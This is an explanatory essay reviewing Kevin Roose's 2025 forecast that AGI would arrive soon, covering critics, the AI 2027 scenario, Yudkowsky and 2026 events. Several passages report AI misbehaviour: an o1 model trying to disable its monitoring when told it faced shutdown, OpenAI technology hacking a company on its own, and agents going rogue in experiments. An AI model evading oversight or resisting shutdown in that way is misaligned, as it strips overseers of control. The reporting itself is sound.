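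That enormous jump came after the column in which he complained about boring chatbots, as did much of his other evidence. His Times colleague Ezra Klein had rated reports from ChatGPT's Deep Research feature "at least the median" of the human researchers he had worked with. Programmers told Roose that AI did most of their coding and that they increasingly supervised it. Jared Friedman, a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, said a quarter of its current startups were using AI to write nearly all their code. Roose himself used AI to prepare for interviews and summarize research papers, though not to write his columns. He found it implausible that anyone who regularly used these systems for serious work could think they had plateaued.

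This evidence supports the claim that progress was fast and had not stopped. But predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how far away it is, and Roose had no measure of how far the models of March 2025 were from it. His most striking numbers came from math and programming, where answers are unusually easy to check, so it is easier to reward a model for getting them right. Young startups are also a favorable test because they write new software and don't have decades of old code to maintain. Klein's comparison is more useful because research reports are messier work, but it is one person's impression of one product.

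### What it would cost to be wrong

Roose's third argument was that people should prepare early because preparing too much is the safer mistake. He thought most of the advice he had heard was worth following anyway. In his view, governments should modernize the energy grid, harden cybersecurity, speed up approval of drugs designed with AI and write rules against the most serious harms, and schools should teach AI literacy. He saw a bigger danger that most people wouldn't notice powerful AI until it took their job or caught them in a scam, much as they had been slow to notice the risks of Facebook and Twitter.

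This is the most robust part of the column because it hardly depends on when AGI arrives. Better cybersecurity is useful in both 2026 and 2036. For the same reason, this part adds nothing to the case that AGI is near, and a reader who thought AGI was twenty years away could accept nearly all of it.

One item on Roose's list of ideas that were sensible "with or without AGI" does depend on the timeline. He proposed that schools favor social and emotional development over "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills". If those skills do not become obsolete soon, students who skipped them will be worse off. He also dismissed a little too quickly the worry that fear of AGI might lead to heavy-handed regulation. He answered that the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI, which made overregulation unlikely in 2025 but did not show that it would be harmless.

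### AI 2027

Three weeks later Roose wrote about a much more detailed forecast, a scenario called "AI 2027". Kokotajlo, who now led the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had spent most of a year on it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. The Star ran Roose's column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

The forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo showed Roose a timeline in which, if current trends held, AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year. By late 2027 or early 2028, it would know more than people do about building advanced AI and could automate its own development. Superintelligence would follow soon after. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next, until one, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs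 every week and threatens to go rogue.

Roose included the view of Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and did not think the forecast was grounded in scientific evidence. Roose also noted that several predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", had proved prescient. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped turn the forecast into a story, was more modest about that record. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

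Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he called some of the group's views extreme, citing Kokotajlo's 70 percent. He also disagreed with a central step in the forecast, because he was "not convinced" that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they needed to reach general intelligence. He was wary of any prediction that assumed smooth, exponential progress with no major bottlenecks. Still, he thought the exercise was worth doing. A week later, Kokotajlo returned to the Hard Fork podcast to discuss the forecast in *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025).

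Roose did not adopt the forecast, but his objections seem inconsistent with his own March column. If skill at coding may not carry over to everything else, his evidence from programmers is weaker than he had made it sound. He also wrote in April that AI tools could "barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck", yet he had just said he expected AGI in 2026. On the face of it, that was a more aggressive timeline than that of the forecasters he was criticizing, since Kokotajlo did not expect even a superhuman coder until early 2027. Perhaps Roose meant something less demanding by AGI, since a system could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do without being better than people at everything. Or perhaps he had not thought very hard about the year.

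### Yudkowsky

In September 2025 Roose profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a far darker view of AI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's president, Nate Soares. The profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), begins with their first meeting, at which Yudkowsky said there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill Roose. Roose writes, "I didn't take it personally," and calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher".

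Roose reported that estimate with some amusement, and it is very far from what he had argued himself. In March he had thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be great or terrible for humanity. He advised preparing for it, including by approving AI-designed drugs faster, while Yudkowsky wanted to stop anyone from building it.

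## What did critics say, and how does the prediction stand in December 2026?

Yudkowsky and Roose disagree about what AGI would do to people, but both think companies could build it. Several critics of the March 2025 column had the more basic complaint that nobody could say what "AGI" meant.

### Could anyone tell if AGI had arrived?

The journalist Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, made this case in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), an interview published less than four weeks after the column. He said AGI has no widely accepted definition with a measurable component, so nobody can establish that a company has reached it. He also thought the idea of a threshold was misleading. He said AI is gradually working its way into business and politics, not arriving all at once as people imagine when they picture Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch, and journalists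 should report on how this is already happening.

In early March, before Roose's column appeared, Read had complained in *the ai backlash backlash* that people used the term AGI for everything from a science-fiction apocalypse to a "particularly powerful new LLM". One of the few verifiable definitions he knew of came from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to documents described by The Information, the companies had agreed that AGI would mean systems that could earn early investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.

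The term "AGI" originally had a narrower purpose. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, traces it to 1997, when people used it to distinguish broad machine intelligence from "expert systems", programs that follow hand-written rules in one specialty. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has changed over time.

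Roose's definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, is clearer than most, but he offered no test for it. He didn't say how many tasks count as almost all, or how well the system has to do them. He wrote that disputes over "real" AGI would mostly not matter. That is reasonable in practice, because an accountant who loses her job to software has the same problem whatever it is called, but it is a poor answer from a forecaster.

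Read and Roose disagree less about the threshold than it might seem. Roose told Griscom in 2023 that he expected AI to overtake people one domain at a time. But his most specific prediction in 2025 was that a company would announce AGI, which sounds a lot like what Read mocked as "a kind of eschatological product announcement".

An op-ed in the Taipei Times (2025) raised a more damaging problem for Roose's argument, which is that prominent people seemed to mean different things by AGI or "powerful AI". Roose and Ezra Klein seemed to mean AI that could match a person at almost any individual task but might still be quite specialized. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman meant Nobel-level work, and Demis Hassabis meant thinking like a human in all respects. Roose had relied on experts and executives making similar predictions, and their agreement counts for less if they were predicting different things.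 The different definitions may also explain why Roose's date was earlier than Hassabis's, since Roose's definition is easier to meet.

### Too close to the industry?

Read accepted that people in the AI industry talk about AGI, but he thought journalists should keep some distance from them and not adopt their framework uncritically. The framework also helps AI companies raise money. Read said Altman in particular stood to gain, because OpenAI's deal with Microsoft at the time let OpenAI leave the partnership once its board declared AGI. He told CJR that journalists could stop using the term "AGI" and still report that AI was powerful.

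Roose had anticipated part of this by citing experts outside the companies. But much of his confidence came from talking to insiders, and Read thought they had little credibility left on timelines because they had been whispering for years that AGI was close. Read quoted an earlier post in which Roose tried to convey how much the mood had changed by saying that people at parties had asked him twice that month, "are you feeling the AGI?"

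In late 2024 Roose and Casey Newton had also spent a weekend at the Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI engineers, safety researchers and policy people. That December, in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his newsletter Platformer, Newton called the conference "long on existential dread" and said he didn't think he had heard anyone argue for faster development. A reporter who regularly attends such events will hear many serious people agree with each other. Newton has since written that he and Roose are "steeped in Silicon Valley founder culture", which he considers contagious. He was explaining why they had started a company, but the remark also supports Read's point about distance.

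The AI Now Institute made a broader version of the argument about money. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal that takes priority over everything else. As an example, it cited former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people would never coordinate to solve climate change anyway. The institute also argued that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems people already live with. It blamed both AI's boosters and those who warn of existential risk, because both describe AI as all-powerful.

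The charge about governments doesn't fit Roose's column very well. He complained that no government had a realistic plan, and he asked for rules against the most serious harms. But he also wanted a modernized energy grid, which the AI companies need for their data centers. The institute also cites his column when it describes the firms' argument that big advances are "just around the corner". That citation may be unfair to Roose, who was giving his own opinion, but Read had warned of this when he said journalists who announce AGI become part of the industry.

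The institute's best evidence against a short timeline is a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in the same month as the column. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Readers who knew the field only through Roose's list of worried experts would not have expected that result. But the survey doesn't rule out a short timeline, because a researcher could expect the current approach to fail and a new one to succeed soon. Companies were already changing their approach by training models to reason, which had produced the jump in math scores that impressed Roose.

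### Who had a stake

When Roose wrote the column, the Times was suing OpenAI, one of the main companies he covered, for copyright infringement. The lawsuit would give him little reason to do Altman a favor.

Newton's connection is to a rival company, Anthropic. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, he discloses that his partner began work there as a software engineer in January 2025 and that they got engaged in February 2026. He writes that his partner found the job independently and will not be a source for his reporting, and that they keep their finances separate except for household expenses. Newton links to the disclosure at the top of any column that is mainly about the AI industry. His partner started the job after Newton published his essay on skepticism. Although the connection is Newton's, it matters more for Roose now that the two journalists own a company together.

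Read has his own grievance, over Vox Media's deal to license its articles to OpenAI. When he wrote a piece for New York magazine, which Vox owns, he asked the company to leave it out of the deal. Vox refused, and he signed anyway because he needed the money.

### Who were the skeptics?

Roose had written that hardened skeptics gave people a false sense of security. Read doubted that many such skeptics were at the top of Roose's profession. He said the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had been a huge driver of the latest hype. He suspected that Roose's impression of the opposition came from social media, where people probably replied to his posts by calling AI a scam. Roose had in fact complained in a post about a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously".

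Newton's essay is the fullest defense of Roose's side of this dispute. Newton contrasted people who think AI "is fake and sucks" with people who, like him, think it is real and dangerous. As evidence that it is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and practical uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. As evidence that it is dangerous, he cited OpenAI's safety tests of its o1 model. When researchers led the model to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal and that its actions were monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, since the test had left the model free to be devious.

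Newton accused dismissive critics of focusing on what AI does badly while developers improved what it does best. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his criticism of language models, had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that models often train on the exact examples he publishes and still fail on slight variations. He also warned against extrapolating from past progress: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't."

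Newton's targets said he had misdescribed them. Marcus conceded in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that some of the essay was "dead-on" but ranked it among Newton's most poorly considered. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, much as he had in reply to Roose in 2022. Read pointed out that Newton admits Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake. Newton seems to have been arguing mostly against a mood on social media, where smug dismissals of AI often annoyed Read too.

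The essay argues well against ignoring AI, but it doesn't support the date Roose predicted for AGI. Newton wrote that no one knew whether large language models would achieve superintelligence, and he recalled that his readers had asked him to avoid predictions.

Read also wanted a prominent believer to explain why AI would transform the world when crypto had not. Roose was well placed to do it, since *Hard Fork* began as a pitch for a crypto show. Much of the answer was already in his March column, which described programmers and researchers using AI for their daily work. Read himself had conceded that AI had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he found it extremely useful for cleaning up transcripts.

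### Has a company claimed AGI?

Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. In the summer of 2026, executives made three statements that come close to that claim.

In July Altman said the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The term usually means the point at which AI advances too fast for humans to follow or control. Altman was speaking days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. His claim is arguably bigger than saying AGI has arrived, but Roose's prediction was about AGI.

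On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had already arrived. Huang was praising a very large customer, since OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and 400,000 more were on the way, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI had not confirmed that the model was AGI, KFBK News Radio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported.

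Huang made the plainest claim, but about another company's model. OpenAI, which built the model, spoke more vaguely of an "AGI era", which could begin with AGI itself or with the belief that it is close. Read strictly, none of these statements is quite the claim Roose predicted, though a generous reading would count OpenAI's, made in September 2026, well within the period he gave. That period runs until the end of 2027, and because OpenAI has already come so close to making the claim, he will probably turn out to be right even on the strict reading.

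Read's prediction also held up fairly well in September. He had said the whole world would never wake up one morning and agree that AGI was here, and that didn't happen in September.

The *Kevin Roose* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymously kept list of AI forecasts, marks the prediction as open but gives 2026 as the predicted arrival of AGI. It quotes two sentences from different parts of the column as if they were one passage. The first is about what companies would claim, and the second, which is harder to defend, is about when Roose expected AGI itself.

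### Do today's systems meet his definition?

If Roose's aside about 2026 was a forecast, it has less than four weeks left to come true.

The best evidence for the prediction arrived on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it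 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Read wrote in March 2025 that there was growing evidence that AI progress was slowing, and this proof makes that look badly wrong. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the view, which the AI Now Institute took from Henry Farrell and other scholars, that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. If the proof counts as a remix of earlier mathematics, so do most human proofs.

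Three days before the proof came out, the research group Epoch AI published much less favorable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

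The two results are compatible. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds, but Epoch's research tasks required work that is harder to check, such as deciding which findings matter. In 2025 the AI Now Institute had complained that companies measured their progress toward AGI with closed-ended questions, and one of its examples was FrontierMath, a test made by Epoch. Epoch's research tasks were closer to what the institute wanted, and the models fell short on them.

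Many people would probably fall short of Epoch's standard too, and Roose's definition only mentions what "a human" can do. But research and analysis are desk work, which should suit language models better than most jobs do. If the best models fall short of a good employee on every task Epoch tried, it is hard to argue that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. AGI in Roose's sense has probably not arrived, and 2026 looks too early. Still, an AI system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is much closer to his forecast than to the slowdown Read described.

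### What Roose is doing now

In June 2026 Roose announced that he was leaving the Times to start a media company with Newton. He wrote that they wanted to "build something we would own", and that the company would take AI progress seriously and be clear-eyed about the risks. He had consulted Claude about the move and, apparently in jest, called Claude "an ensouled pile of matrix multiplications". He ended with advice from Floyd Norris, a former Times columnist, that reporters earn respect "not by being a cheerleader but by being accurate", including about people they criticize.

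*Hard Fork* ended in September. That month Roose and Newton announced *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with NPR. Newton writes that they plan to publish twice a week and that the show will be on the radio from early 2027. Roose is also a contributing writer at The Atlantic, according to his website. The magazine's chief executive has made the case for a deal with OpenAI, which Roose's former newspaper, The New York Times, sued.

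Roose's history of the race to build superintelligence, *The AGI Chronicles*, is based on more than 150 interviews. It came out in the fall and became a Times bestseller. Kirkus Reviews describes it as a record of "the strangest decade in our history", in which computational statistics turned into AI "for better or for worse". NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) points out that industry insiders had spent months warning that AI might escape human control, but the billionaires behind it had been fighting about that possibility for a decade or more.

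Read had complained that talk of AGI turned a technology into "a messianic event". Roose now seems to be treating that faith as something to report on, which is closer to the distance Read asked for. (The name *Machine Gods* suggests that he and Newton are also enjoying it.)

Roose sounds more alarmed than he did in the March column, where he left open how AGI would turn out. He said in a 1 October interview, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." Danger was also prominent in his November review of the year with David Remnick, WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. The program's summary lists AI agents that went rogue in experiments, fears of economic collapse and human extinction, and a voter backlash against data centers, but no date for AGI. It also includes the news that Anthropic, a small startup when Roose spent several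 weeks there in 2023, has gone public and is now one of the largest companies in the world.
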